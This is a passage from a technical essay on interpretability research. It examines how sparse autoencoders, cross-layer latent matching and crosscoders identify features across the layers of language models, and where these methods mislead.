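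Finding the right features at every layer would not be enough if no single layer did the whole computation. For example, a toy network has $d$ on-or-off inputs, only a few of which are on at a time, and computes the AND of every pair. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs, but a single MLP can approximately compute all their ANDs with about as many neurons as inputs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and activates if at least two of them are on. Averaging over all the neurons that read both A and B indicates whether both are on. Each of these neurons also responds to other pairs, but the other pairs mostly differ from neuron to neuron, so the interference largely averages out.

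If we distribute the neurons at random over ten MLP layers, and they write the ANDs to a part of the residual stream that none of them reads, the stream after the tenth layer is the same as it would be with a single MLP.

The output of any one of these MLPs contains only about a tenth of the contributions to "A and B", so an SAE trained on that output has no access to the rest. The residual stream accumulates the contributions, but before the last layer it contains only unfinished sums. After the first layer, the signal for "A and B" has a tenth of its final strength. The random interference is also about three times larger relative to the signal than at the end, because averaging over a tenth of the neurons leaves $\sqrt{10}$ times as much noise. An SAE trained there would probably return a jumble of partly computed ANDs.

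After the tenth layer, an SAE might well find a latent for "A and B". Someone comparing the SAEs layer by layer would then see this feature emerge gradually but find no single layer that computes it. However, this network is a constructed example, and a trained model may not spread a computation so thoroughly across layers. The most convincing evidence from a real model would be a circuit with variables that no single MLP contains.

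### Features that disappear from the dictionary

The sparsity penalty can also remove features from the dictionary. Let $a$ and $b$ be orthogonal unit vectors representing two features, and suppose that both features are always active together with strength 1. The activation is then $a + b$. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs it perfectly, with an L1 penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single latent with the direction $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$ also reconstructs it perfectly, but its activation is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41. A penalty on the number of active latents also favors the single latent, since it uses one instead of two. Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, warned that SAEs might for this reason learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

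It might seem that the SAE would keep the two features apart if it also saw each of them alone. But let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be 1 or 0 depending on whether each feature is present, and consider three latents:

$$f_a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_a - x_b), \qquad f_b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_b - x_a), \qquad f_{ab} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_a + x_b - 1)$$

A dictionary with three latents, one each for $a$ alone, $b$ alone and $a + b$, reconstructs all three inputs perfectly with only one latent active at a time. It has a lower sparsity penalty than a dictionary with just two latents, one for $a$ and one for $b$. But its latent for $a$ is inactive whenever $b$ is present.

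*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on small networks with known features. Each input paired one of two features, such as colours, with one of two others, such as shapes. When the two features in each pair had identical strengths, only one of five SAEs found even a single true feature. When the strengths varied independently, which should make the features easier to separate, the SAEs learned combinations almost every time. More of the SAEs found the true features when three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature, but they did not do so reliably.

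The toy setup favours combinations because it has as many pairs as features. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there would be 200 features and 10,000 pairs. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when the pairs are rare enough. But the problem also occurs outside toy models with an L1 penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that an SAE mixes correlated features if its L0, the average number of active latents, is too low, and that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Bussmann and colleagues add that these distortions get worse as dictionaries grow, because there is room for more combinations.

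Suppose a later layer uses only the colour red, but the dictionary has latents for "red triangle", "red circle" and "red square" and none for "red". That single dependence between layers then appears as three, and researchers have no "red" latent to switch off to test it. Whether "red" and "triangle" are separate units for the model depends partly on whether later layers use them separately, but an SAE's training data contains no information about later layers.

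Feature absorption, a related problem, can make a layer appear to compute a feature that it only received. Bussmann and colleagues found an example of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words and names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent stopped firing on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" latent had taken over. If the SAE at one layer had this gap and the SAE at the next layer didn't, the feature "female" would seem to appear for the first time at the later layer when the model processed "Lily".

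Bussmann and colleagues reduce these distortions with Matryoshka SAEs, which contain several nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so its latents have to stay general and keep firing even when a more specific latent is available. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced absorption and made latents less similar to one another, but slightly worsened reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE still trains on activations from only one layer, so its latents are no more closely connected to those at other layers.

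### Reconstruction errors in a causal chain

An SAE never reconstructs its input exactly. Every activation is the sum of a reconstruction and an error, $h = \hat{h} + \varepsilon$, and no latent accounts for $\varepsilon$. When a researcher traces a latent at layer 11 back to layer 10, some of its input therefore comes from the layer 10 error. The researcher can keep the error, which preserves the model's behaviour but leaves part of the explanation unlabelled, or drop it, which leaves an explanation made only of latents that describes a different computation.

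Small errors can have large effects when the next step has a threshold. Suppose the SAE makes both inputs of the "hot dog" neuron slightly too small, 0.9 instead of 1. The squared error is 1% of the original's squared length, which would usually count as an excellent reconstruction. But the neuron's output falls from 1 to $0.9 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$. If two outputs like this go through another SAE with the same error, they shrink to 0.72, and the next AND neuron outputs $0.72 + 0.72 - 1 = 0.44$. After a third round the output is zero, even though each reconstruction had a squared error of only 1%.

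Researchers can isolate a latent's effect by holding the reconstruction error constant. Ma and colleagues keep the error in place while they remove latents. Hoang and colleagues compare a latent's effects across contexts, and they omit the error both when the latent is present and when it is absent. Neither approach shows what the error contributes. Ma and colleagues cite evidence from Engels and colleagues that the error can contain structure and affect behaviour.

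A circuit for verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B suggests what the SAE error may contain. The model has to choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate". An important latent for a plural subject at layer 18 gets much of its input from the error at layer 17, so tracing it back soon leads to an unlabelled part. Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs destroyed the model's performance, and restoring a small group of latents in the later middle layers fully recovered it. One possible explanation is that the errors contain half-computed features that later layers complete, much as in the toy network of scattered ANDs. This result is preliminary, and an attempt to test the explanation with a crosscoder did not get past training.

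### What is lost and what is only unlinked

Much of what per-layer SAEs leave out may be recoverable. Researchers still have the original model, so they can compare latents from different layers or intervene on one latent and measure the effect on another. Duplicates are the easiest case, because copies of the same feature should be active on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues accept that grouping SAE latents by their activity after training could in theory give the same simplification as crosscoders. They expect this to be difficult in practice, partly because SAE training is random, so two runs can divide the same activations into different latents.

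Per-layer SAEs also take less computation to train. For the same total number of latents, training 18 of them for an 18-layer model takes one eighteenth of the computation of a crosscoder that covers all 18 layers. This comparison overstates the SAEs' advantage, since they use many of their latents for duplicates. But even at equal loss, they needed only about half as much computation as the crosscoder at large budgets. Researchers can also train an SAE for a single layer if they only need one.

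There are reasons besides saving compute to describe each layer separately. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses one dictionary for all layers but applies it to each layer's activations in turn. It argues that a single set of latent activations for the whole model would make it hard to follow how information flows, because one couldn't plot a latent's activity from layer to layer. The stream's content also changes between layers, since early layers mostly represent the token itself and later ones can represent complex properties of the surrounding text. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a graph that skips the intermediate layers probably differs from the model's own causal structure. The graph with 13 latents is repetitive, but it follows the order in which the model works.

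Composed latents are harder to repair. If a dictionary contains "red triangle", "red circle" and "blue triangle", their directions have parts in common, and a second SAE trained on those directions might find "red". Leask and colleagues did something similar with meta-SAEs and found that many latents break down into more basic ones. But if two features always occur together with the same relative strength, no method can separate them using that layer's activations alone. One would have to look at how earlier layers produced them or how later layers use them.

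Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give some idea of how often information missing from one layer's list can be found at another layer. They compared the latents active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason, since Matryoshka SAEs showed a similar pattern.

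Bolik and colleagues then applied the same SAE to the model's activations at earlier layers for the sentence with the adjective. In the middle layers of their main model, Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the missing latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in both early and late layers. A list of the latents active at one layer can therefore omit something that the model represented a few layers before and may already have used. However, because the check uses an encoder trained on one layer to look for features at others, it can miss a feature whose direction changes between layers.

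## Finding the same feature at different layers

To tell which features at layer 11 are new, researchers first have to recognise the ones already present at layer 10. They compare latents from the two layers and may treat a pair as the same feature if both have nearly the same decoder direction, fire on the same tokens, or have the same causal effect. Two latents have the same causal effect if removing either one changes the model's later activity and output in the same way.

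Directions are the easiest to compare because this requires only the dictionaries' weights. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product for directions of length 1. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.02. The best match for a direction among 16,384 random ones would usually have a similarity of only about 0.08. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but two directions that similar are still more than 70 degrees apart.

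### When the criteria disagree

Suppose the feature "this token is *dog*" has the direction $u$ at layer 10, and each of the next three layers turns it by 30 degrees towards a direction $v$ at right angles to $u$. A layer can do this by subtracting some of the old direction and adding some of the new one. The cosine similarity between the feature's directions is 0.87 for neighbouring layers, 0.5 for layers 10 and 12, and 0 for layers 10 and 13. Someone who compares directions would match the feature between neighbouring layers but not between layers 10 and 13, even though a latent for it would fire on exactly the same tokens at all four layers.

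Whether two features count as the same under the causal criterion depends on the intervention used. Removing the feature at layer 10 also removes it at layer 13, so removing it at either layer leaves the later layers without "dog". But if those layers read the feature along $v$, adding $u$ to the stream at layer 13 does nothing, while adding $v$ has the full effect. Features in real models also seem to change direction, judging by the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained around a single MLP.

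Two latents can also fire on the same tokens without being the same feature. In a sample of text where Dallas is the only place in Texas mentioned, latents for "Dallas" and "Texas" could fire on the same tokens, and matching by activity would merge two steps of a computation into one feature. Intermediate similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues list a similarity of 0.458 between a latent for "cant", as in "cantonment", and a latent at the next layer for "Cantonese". The words share some letters, but few people would call the two latents the same feature.

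### One dictionary for every layer

If all layers share one dictionary, latent 30 at layer 2 is also latent 30 at layer 4, so no matching is needed. Before SAEs became common, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this approach on BERT, a 12-layer language model, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They pooled the activations of all layers and learned one set of directions by sparse coding, which has no encoder and instead solves a small optimisation problem for each activation vector. To see where the model uses a latent, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer. These averages changed fairly smoothly across layers, with some latents peaking in early layers and others building up gradually and peaking late.

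However, a latent with the same number can have different meanings at different layers. One latent responds to the word "left". At layer 0, its strongest activations include "left his family", "left hand" and "left wing", but by layer 4 they are all on "left" in the sense of departing. Its activation at layer 4 distinguishes the verb from other uses about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another latent responds at layer 10 to unit conversions such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)", which account for 95.5% of its 200 strongest activations. At layers 4 and 6, none of its strongest activations are conversions, and it responds to parentheses and numbers instead. Yun and colleagues describe this as a feature that develops over several layers. It is one feature if features are defined by direction, but at least two if they are defined by the inputs that activate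 them. The model may well build the later feature from parentheses and numbers, but the shared direction is not enough to establish that it does.

For *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their main SAEs had 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, with at most 32 active on each activation vector. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers.

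Most of the latents that fired on a single prompt fired at only one layer. Over 10 million tokens, however, most latents fired at several layers, because the layer varied from token to token. To measure this, Lawson and colleagues calculated the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by the latent's activation there. For example, if a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength, its variance is 0 for each token and 9 for the two together. On average, a latent's variance over the whole dataset was between 54% and 88% of the total variance over all latents, and this share broadly increased with model size. Its variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over the dataset.

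A feature may persist across layers even if a single latent doesn't stay active for it. If the feature changes direction, a shared dictionary may need a different latent for it at each layer. Lawson and colleagues looked for such copies and found few pairs of latents with very similar directions, but this check would miss a feature that had turned by 60 degrees. They also tried tuned lenses, learned linear maps that translate each layer's residual stream into the coordinates of the last layer, but these only modestly increased the number of layers at which latents were active on a given prompt. The limit of 32 active latents could also contribute, since an unchanged feature's latent becomes inactive when 32 others become stronger.

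The criteria also disagree for crosscoders, whose latents read from several layers at once. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight places in the residual stream of four language models. Judging by the lengths of the decoder directions, the average latent spanned the equivalent of more than seven layers. They also measured how much each latent changed when they set one layer's activations to zero at a time, and by this measure the average latent depended on only about two layers.

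### Matching dictionaries after training

Researchers can also keep a separate dictionary for each layer and match the latents afterwards. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced SAE Match in *Mechanistic Permutability*. The method uses only the dictionaries' weights, so it needs no text. They tested it mainly on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, which have 16,384 latents per layer.

Activations differ in scale between layers, because the residual stream gets longer as the layers add to it. Gemma Scope's decoder directions all have length 1, so they contain no information about scale, but the thresholds do. Each latent $i$ has a threshold $\theta_i$. It outputs zero if its input is below the threshold and passes the input on unchanged if it is above, and the thresholds tend to rise along with the length of the stream. Balagansky and colleagues fold the threshold into the other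 weights:

$$e_i' = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are the latent's encoder direction and offset, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The rescaling divides the latent's activation by $\theta_i$ and multiplies its decoder direction by $\theta_i$, so the reconstruction stays the same. The length of $d_i'$ now depends on the latent's typical scale, so a comparison of two latents takes into account both their scales and the angle between their decoder directions.

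The method then looks for the one-to-one matching $\pi$ between the latents of layers A and B that minimises the total squared difference. For the decoder directions, this is

$$\min_\pi \sum_i \big\lVert d_i'^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}'^{(B)} \big\rVert^2 .$$

Rearranging the latents doesn't change their lengths, so minimising the total squared distance between matched directions is the same as maximising the sum of their dot products. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms can solve without trying every possible matching. Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder weights, but decoder directions alone worked about as well, while encoder directions alone did much worse.

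The one-to-one matching with the highest total score doesn't always give each latent its best match. Suppose that latent $a$ scores 0.9 with $x$ and 0.8 with $y$, while latent $b$ scores 0.85 with $x$ and 0.1 with $y$. Both score highest with $x$. Matching $a$ with $x$ and $b$ with $y$ gives a total of 1.0, but matching $a$ with $y$ and $b$ with $x$ gives 1.65, so $a$ isn't matched with $x$. A one-to-one matching also matches every latent, including those whose features are new. And if one dictionary splits "punctuation" into commas, full stops and question marks, only one of those three latents can match the broader latent.

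Balagansky and colleagues judged the matches by asking a language model whether the published descriptions of two matched latents, also written by a language model, had the same meaning. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, they found that similarity declined gradually with distance but remained significant for about five layers. They could match distant layers directly or chain the matches between neighbouring layers. Chaining worked reasonably well for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but got worse with distance as errors accumulated.

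In the early layers, almost no matched pairs had the same description, although some fired together. The number of pairs with the same description began to rise after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the early mismatches mainly to differences in sparsity between the SAEs. The SAEs they used for layers 2, 3 and 4 had L0 values of 141, 59 and 125. If one SAE uses more than twice as many latents per token as the next, many of its active latents can't have an active partner. Matches between SAEs with more similar L0 values predicted the next layer's activations better.

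They also used the matches to skip a layer by encoding the stream at one layer, transferring each activation to the matching latent at the next layer, and decoding the result with that layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this made the language model's predictions only slightly worse. But using the earlier layer's reconstruction unchanged worked at least as well. The stream changes so little over a single layer that this test is weak evidence that individual matches are right.

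### Following a feature through the network

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped the one-to-one requirement and matched each latent to the earlier latent with the most similar decoder direction. For the activations of Gemma 2 2B at layers 14 and 15, this simpler method predicted the later layer better than one-to-one matching did. Folding the thresholds hardly changed the matches, but it helped convert activations from one layer's scale to the next.

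They compared each latent in the stream after a layer with latents in the stream before it and in the outputs of the layer's MLP and attention block. The best similarity in each place suggests where the latent came from:

| Best match in the earlier stream | Best match in MLP or attention output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated (inherited from the previous layer) |
| High | High | Processed |
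| Low | High | Newborn |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

The search runs backwards from latents that exist after a layer, so it has no label for features that the layer removes. A forward search might find latents that have no match at the next layer, but this wouldn't show that the layer removed the feature, because the next dictionary could lack a latent for it even if the feature is still there.

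Laptev and colleagues first checked the similarities against activity on ordinary text, stories, mathematics and Python code. For each active latent, they recorded which of its matches were also active. Latents with high similarity were generally active together. In the later layers, more latents were active with only their match in the earlier stream. After layer 18, fewer were active with only their match in the MLP output, which suggests that the model forms fewer new features there. But the largest group of latents had no active match. The same latent could also fall into different groups on different tokens, so "inherited" and "newborn" don't always describe fixed properties of a latent.

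They then removed matched latents at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the latent at the end of the layer stopped firing. Removing the best match was more effective than removing a random one of the top five, so cosine similarity contains information about causes. When a latent had active matches in several places, switching it off usually required removing all of them, and often even that didn't stop it firing, so the method had missed some of its causes.

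Laptev and colleagues linked matching latents from layer to layer to build flow graphs, which they used for steering, or strengthening and weakening latents to change what a model writes. In one experiment, they traced ten physics-related latents through the network and selected related latents by hand. They weakened these while the model continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and a language model rated the results for topic and coherence. Weakening latents at several layers suppressed the topic more than weakening only the original ten, and worked over a wider range of strengths. In other experiments, they strengthened latents for themes such as religion and weddings. Using several layers typically made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent.

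Flow graphs are therefore useful for finding latents to steer with, but the steering experiments don't test whether latents are correctly labeled as inherited or new. Weakening a physics latent can make text about physics less likely in either case, and a person had already removed latents whose descriptions didn't fit the theme.

Matches can go wrong because a nearest neighbour always exists, even if the feature has no predecessor. In the flow graph for a layer 24 latent about particle physics, the matches at layers 8 to 23 mostly have descriptions related to particle physics. The latent at layer 7 has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP latent about datasets, but only 0.3 to its best match in the earlier stream, which is about dark matter experiments. Laptev and colleagues call the layer 7 latent "processed", although they cut off graphs below a similarity of 0.5 in one of their steering experiments.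 Further back, the chain passes through a latent about survey data at layer 2 and ends at layer 0 with one about neglect or care in family relationships.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

A latent can also lack a match because of the random weights the SAE started from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia 160M and 30% of their 131,072 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

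The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were added. After nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had still not appeared in any of the others. The latents that fired most often tended to be shared, but many of the rest also had clear descriptions, so an interpretable latent won't necessarily appear in another run. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

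Differences between SAE seeds can look like differences between layers. Suppose every feature continues unchanged from one layer to the next, and researchers train an SAE on each layer with a different seed. If only 42% of latents match between seeds, as in Pythia 160M, the other 58% will seem new even though the model has created no new features. A fair comparison would first measure how well two SAEs for the same layer match, and then how much worse the match is between layers.

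The published results for Gemma may also look better than they should because all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned this from the Google DeepMind team, and they think the success of SAE Match probably depends on it. The main flow graphs use Gemma Scope too. SAEs that start with the same directions and train on similar activations may end up with similar latents. Balagansky and colleagues found large differences between latents with the same number in neighbouring layers, so the common seed doesn't simply keep the latents in order. However, it could still make dictionaries easier to match than independently trained ones.

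### Features with more than one source

Even perfect matching could only identify features that persist across layers. A feature composed from several earlier ones has no single earlier counterpart, and matching criteria can wrongly pair it with one of its components as if the two were the same feature.

Suppose that in a million tokens, "dog" is active on 100, "preceded by *hot*" on 200, and both on 10. A later feature for "hot dog, the food" is then active on those 10. Both earlier features are active whenever "food" is, so a test that only checks whether the earlier latent is active at the same time would accept either. But "food" is active on only a tenth of the "dog" tokens and a twentieth of the tokens preceded by "hot". One-to-one matching can only pair "food" with one of the two earlier features or with something unrelated. If the direction for "food" is orthogonal to both of the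 others, comparing directions won't find either of them.

Removing an earlier latent doesn't show whether it is a copy of the later "food" latent, because the later one switches off whether the researcher removes "dog" or an earlier copy of "food". Activating latents can distinguish the two cases, because an earlier copy of "food" would activate the later one by itself, whereas "dog" would not.

At best, a flow graph will label "food" as newborn and find a similar direction in the MLP's output. This identifies the MLP that produced the feature, but not the features that the MLP combined to produce it. Considering the five most similar latents instead of one doesn't solve this, because the combined features can point in any direction. Researchers could instead search for pairs of earlier latents whose joint activity predicts the later one, but a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million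 pairs. Even if a pair predicted the later latent perfectly, researchers would need causal attribution between latents to show that the model uses that pair.

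## Crosscoders, which share one dictionary among layers

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one set of latents for several layers together. Each latent has a single activation per token, shared by all layers, and a separate decoder direction at each layer. The feature "this token is *dog*" then needs only one latent, even if its direction turns by 30 degrees from each layer to the next. The crosscoders of Lindsey and colleagues thus identify a feature across layers by the inputs on which it is active, whereas the shared dictionary of Yun and colleagues identifies it by its direction.

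### One activation, many decoders

Let $x^\ell$ be the model's activation at layer $\ell$ for one token. The crosscoder adds up evidence for latent $i$ from all the layers and then uses the resulting activation $f_i$ to rebuild each of them:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell e_i^\ell \cdot x^\ell + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^\ell = b^\ell + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^\ell$$

Here $e_i^\ell$ and $d_i^\ell$ are the latent's encoder and decoder directions at layer $\ell$, and $b_i$ and $b^\ell$ are constant offsets. With only one layer, this is an ordinary SAE. Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two different models, or one model at several stages of training, by taking the vectors $x^\ell$ from each model or stage.

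The ReLU comes after the sum, so weak signals at several layers can together activate a latent that none of them would activate alone. This should help with cross-layer superposition. In the toy network that spreads its ANDs across ten MLPs, each MLP's output contains about a tenth of the signal for "A and B". A crosscoder trained on all ten outputs can add the tenths together.

Training minimises the loss

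$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert x^\ell - \hat{x}^\ell \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert_2 .$$

The decoder directions no longer have to have length 1. Their norms indicate how strongly the latent contributes at each layer, and the penalty multiplies the latent's activation by the sum of these norms. Lindsey and colleagues preferred this sum to the perhaps more natural choice of joining all of a latent's decoder directions into one long vector and using its norm, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert^2}$, because the sum allows a fair comparison with SAEs and helps to reveal features that belong to particular layers.

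The comparison is fair because one can write 18 separate SAEs as a crosscoder in which each latent reads and writes at a single layer, without changing the loss. If a crosscoder reaches a lower loss, the improvement must come from sharing latents. With the joint norm, the penalty on a latent with norm 1 at all 18 layers would be $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ instead of 18. The crosscoder would then get a smaller penalty just for spreading its latents over many layers.

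The sum can remove a latent completely from a layer where it is weak, while the joint norm shrinks the latent by the same proportion at every layer. Suppose a latent always has activation 1, the feature's true strength at three layers is 1, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\lambda = 0.2$. With the sum, the best decoder norm at each layer is the true strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative, which gives 0.9, 0.2 and 0. The joint norm gives about 0.90, 0.27 and 0.09. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, likewise report that the sum leads to latents that belong to only one of two models, while the joint norm does not. Lindsey and colleagues accept that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents when neither the comparison nor layer-specific features matter.

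In this example, however, the feature was present at the third layer with strength 0.1, and the crosscoder gave it a decoder norm of zero there. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this error in a crosscoder that compared two versions of Gemma 2 2B. They largely removed it by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of active latents per token. A decoder norm of zero at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent there, at least in a crosscoder trained with the penalty.

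Merging duplicates also doesn't reduce the penalty. One latent with norm 1 at each of two layers adds 2 to the penalty when its activation is 1. Two latents that are active on the same tokens, each with norm 1 at one layer, also add 2 in total when their activations are 1. Merging helps because the number of latents is limited, and a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error at both layers while using only one place in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that training will therefore tend to produce shared latents when latents are scarce. A crosscoder with latents to spare could keep its duplicates without increasing the penalty.

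### Restricting where latents read and write

The basic crosscoder is acausal, meaning its latents read from and write to every layer it covers. Information from layer 15 can help determine whether a latent is active, and that latent then helps reconstruct layer 5, even though layer 15 cannot influence layer 5 in the model. This is harmless when cataloguing features, but in a causal graph it would allow arrows from later layers to earlier ones.

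In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. A "dog" latent, for example, might read at layer 1 and write to every layer from layer 1 on. If a "food" latent at layer 10 depends on the part of the stream that the "dog" latent rebuilds there, a researcher can attribute that dependence directly to "dog" as read at layer 1, without tracing a chain of copies through the layers between. The crosscoder doesn't show how the MLP combined "dog" with "preceded by *hot*", because it only rebuilds the stream before and after that step.

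Strictly causal crosscoders predict only what the model computes after the point each latent reads from. Cross-layer transcoders are strictly causal crosscoders that predict MLP outputs. The crosscoder used to separate new from inherited latents around a single MLP also restricted where its latents read from.

Lindsey and colleagues found that both causal variants help simplify graphs of interactions between latents, but left open how to check that these graphs are faithful to the model. They also note that strictly causal crosscoders of this design can't capture what attention layers compute.

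### Eighteen layers with one crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether layers share enough structure to make a shared dictionary worthwhile. They trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They normalised each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally, and used the same penalty strength for both methods. For each compute budget, they searched for the best number of latents and training steps.

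With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. But each crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder direction at all 18 layers, so at large compute budgets the SAEs needed only about half as much computation to reach the same loss.

The loss adds up the penalty over layers, so it measures how sparsely each layer can be described on its own. Lindsey and colleagues also compared how many latents are active in a description of the whole model, adding up the active latents of all 18 SAEs. By this count, the crosscoder's description was much sparser for the same reconstruction error. This is partly because a feature that persists through all 18 layers counts once in the crosscoder and 18 times in the SAEs, even though the single crosscoder latent still has 18 decoder directions. However, one latent could not replace the 18 copies if the feature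 varied independently from layer to layer, because a latent has only one activation per token and its strengths at different layers always have the same ratio. The low reconstruction error means that this fixed ratio is a reasonable approximation for much of what the residual stream contains.

I think this is good evidence of persistence, but not of composition. The stream carries earlier additions forward, so activations at different layers would be strongly correlated even if the later layers computed very little. An acausal crosscoder could reduce the 13 latents of the "hot dog" example to three and still contain no connection from "dog" to "food".

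The weakly causal crosscoder used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal one and slightly less efficiently than the SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues thought it might overtake the SAEs if the decoder skipped inactive latents. But it needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal crosscoder for similar performance. This may be because each of its latents reads from a single layer and can't combine partial signals from several. If a feature becomes readable at layer 8 on some tokens and at layer 11 on others, a weakly causal crosscoder may need two latents for it.

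They also tried restricting each latent to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers, hoping to get most of the benefit with less computation. With $K = 1$ this is a set of separate SAEs, and with $K = 18$ it is the full crosscoder. The loss changed about linearly between the two, so no window size was a particularly good compromise. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same computation. If most features lasted for only three or four layers, widening the window beyond that should have helped little.

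### Features that grow, fade and turn

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents across the 18 layers. Most latents' norms peaked at one layer. Some fell suddenly away from the peak, but many changed gradually, and many latents had a substantial norm at most or even all layers.

Cross-layer superposition should produce gradual growth, but other processes can produce the same profile. Suppose the decoder norm for "food" is 0.6 after layer 6 and 1 after layer 7. The MLPs of both layers may have computed the feature from "dog" and "preceded by *hot*", with layer 6 adding 0.6 and layer 7 adding 0.4. Or layer 6 may have computed it alone, and layer 7 may have read "food" from the stream and added two thirds of what was there, which is also 0.4. A crosscoder trained on the residual stream can't distinguish these two models, because their activations are identical.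 Removing what layer 6 added would distinguish them, because layer 7 will still add 0.4 if it computes the feature itself, and nothing if it only amplifies it.

Averaging over tokens can also make growth look gradual. For example, a feature might appear at full strength at layer 6 on half of the tokens and at layer 9 on the other half. If the latent has activation 1 on all of them, the decoder norm that minimises the squared error is 0.5 at layers 6 to 8 and 1 from layer 9 onwards. The profile then has an intermediate stage that doesn't exist on any token.

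A gradual decline in a feature's decoder norm can also mislead, because Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer before training. If the residual stream's norm doubles while the feature's contribution stays the same, the feature's decoder norm halves, even though no layer has removed any of the feature.

The decoder directions also changed across layers. Some latents kept nearly the same direction wherever they had an appreciable norm. Others changed direction at about the same rate as their norm fell, and some persisted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. In a random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent had a large norm. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream doesn't just passively carry these features forward.

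But a drifting latent is not necessarily one feature that changes direction. It could also combine the inputs and the output of a computation. In the five-layer "hot dog" example, if the three features have orthogonal directions and strength 1, the 13 separate latents have a total cost of 13 on a "hot dog" token. A single latent that is active only on such tokens can write the sum of "dog" and "preceded by *hot*" at the first two layers and the sum of all three features at the others. It rebuilds all five layers perfectly and costs

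$$2\sqrt{2} + 3\sqrt{3} \approx 8.0 .$$

Other latents would cover "dog" and "preceded by *hot*" when they occur separately. The same incentive creates composed latents in an SAE, but here the composed latent extends over several layers. Its decoder direction changes at the layer where the model computes "food", so the crosscoder represents a step of the computation as a single feature that drifts. This is only a possibility in an idealised example. To rule it out for a real latent, a researcher would have to check separately what its directions mean at early and late layers. Lindsey and colleagues did not systematically assess what their latents mean, but their impression was that the latents were about as interpretable as those of SAEs.

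### Writing to eight layers but reading from two

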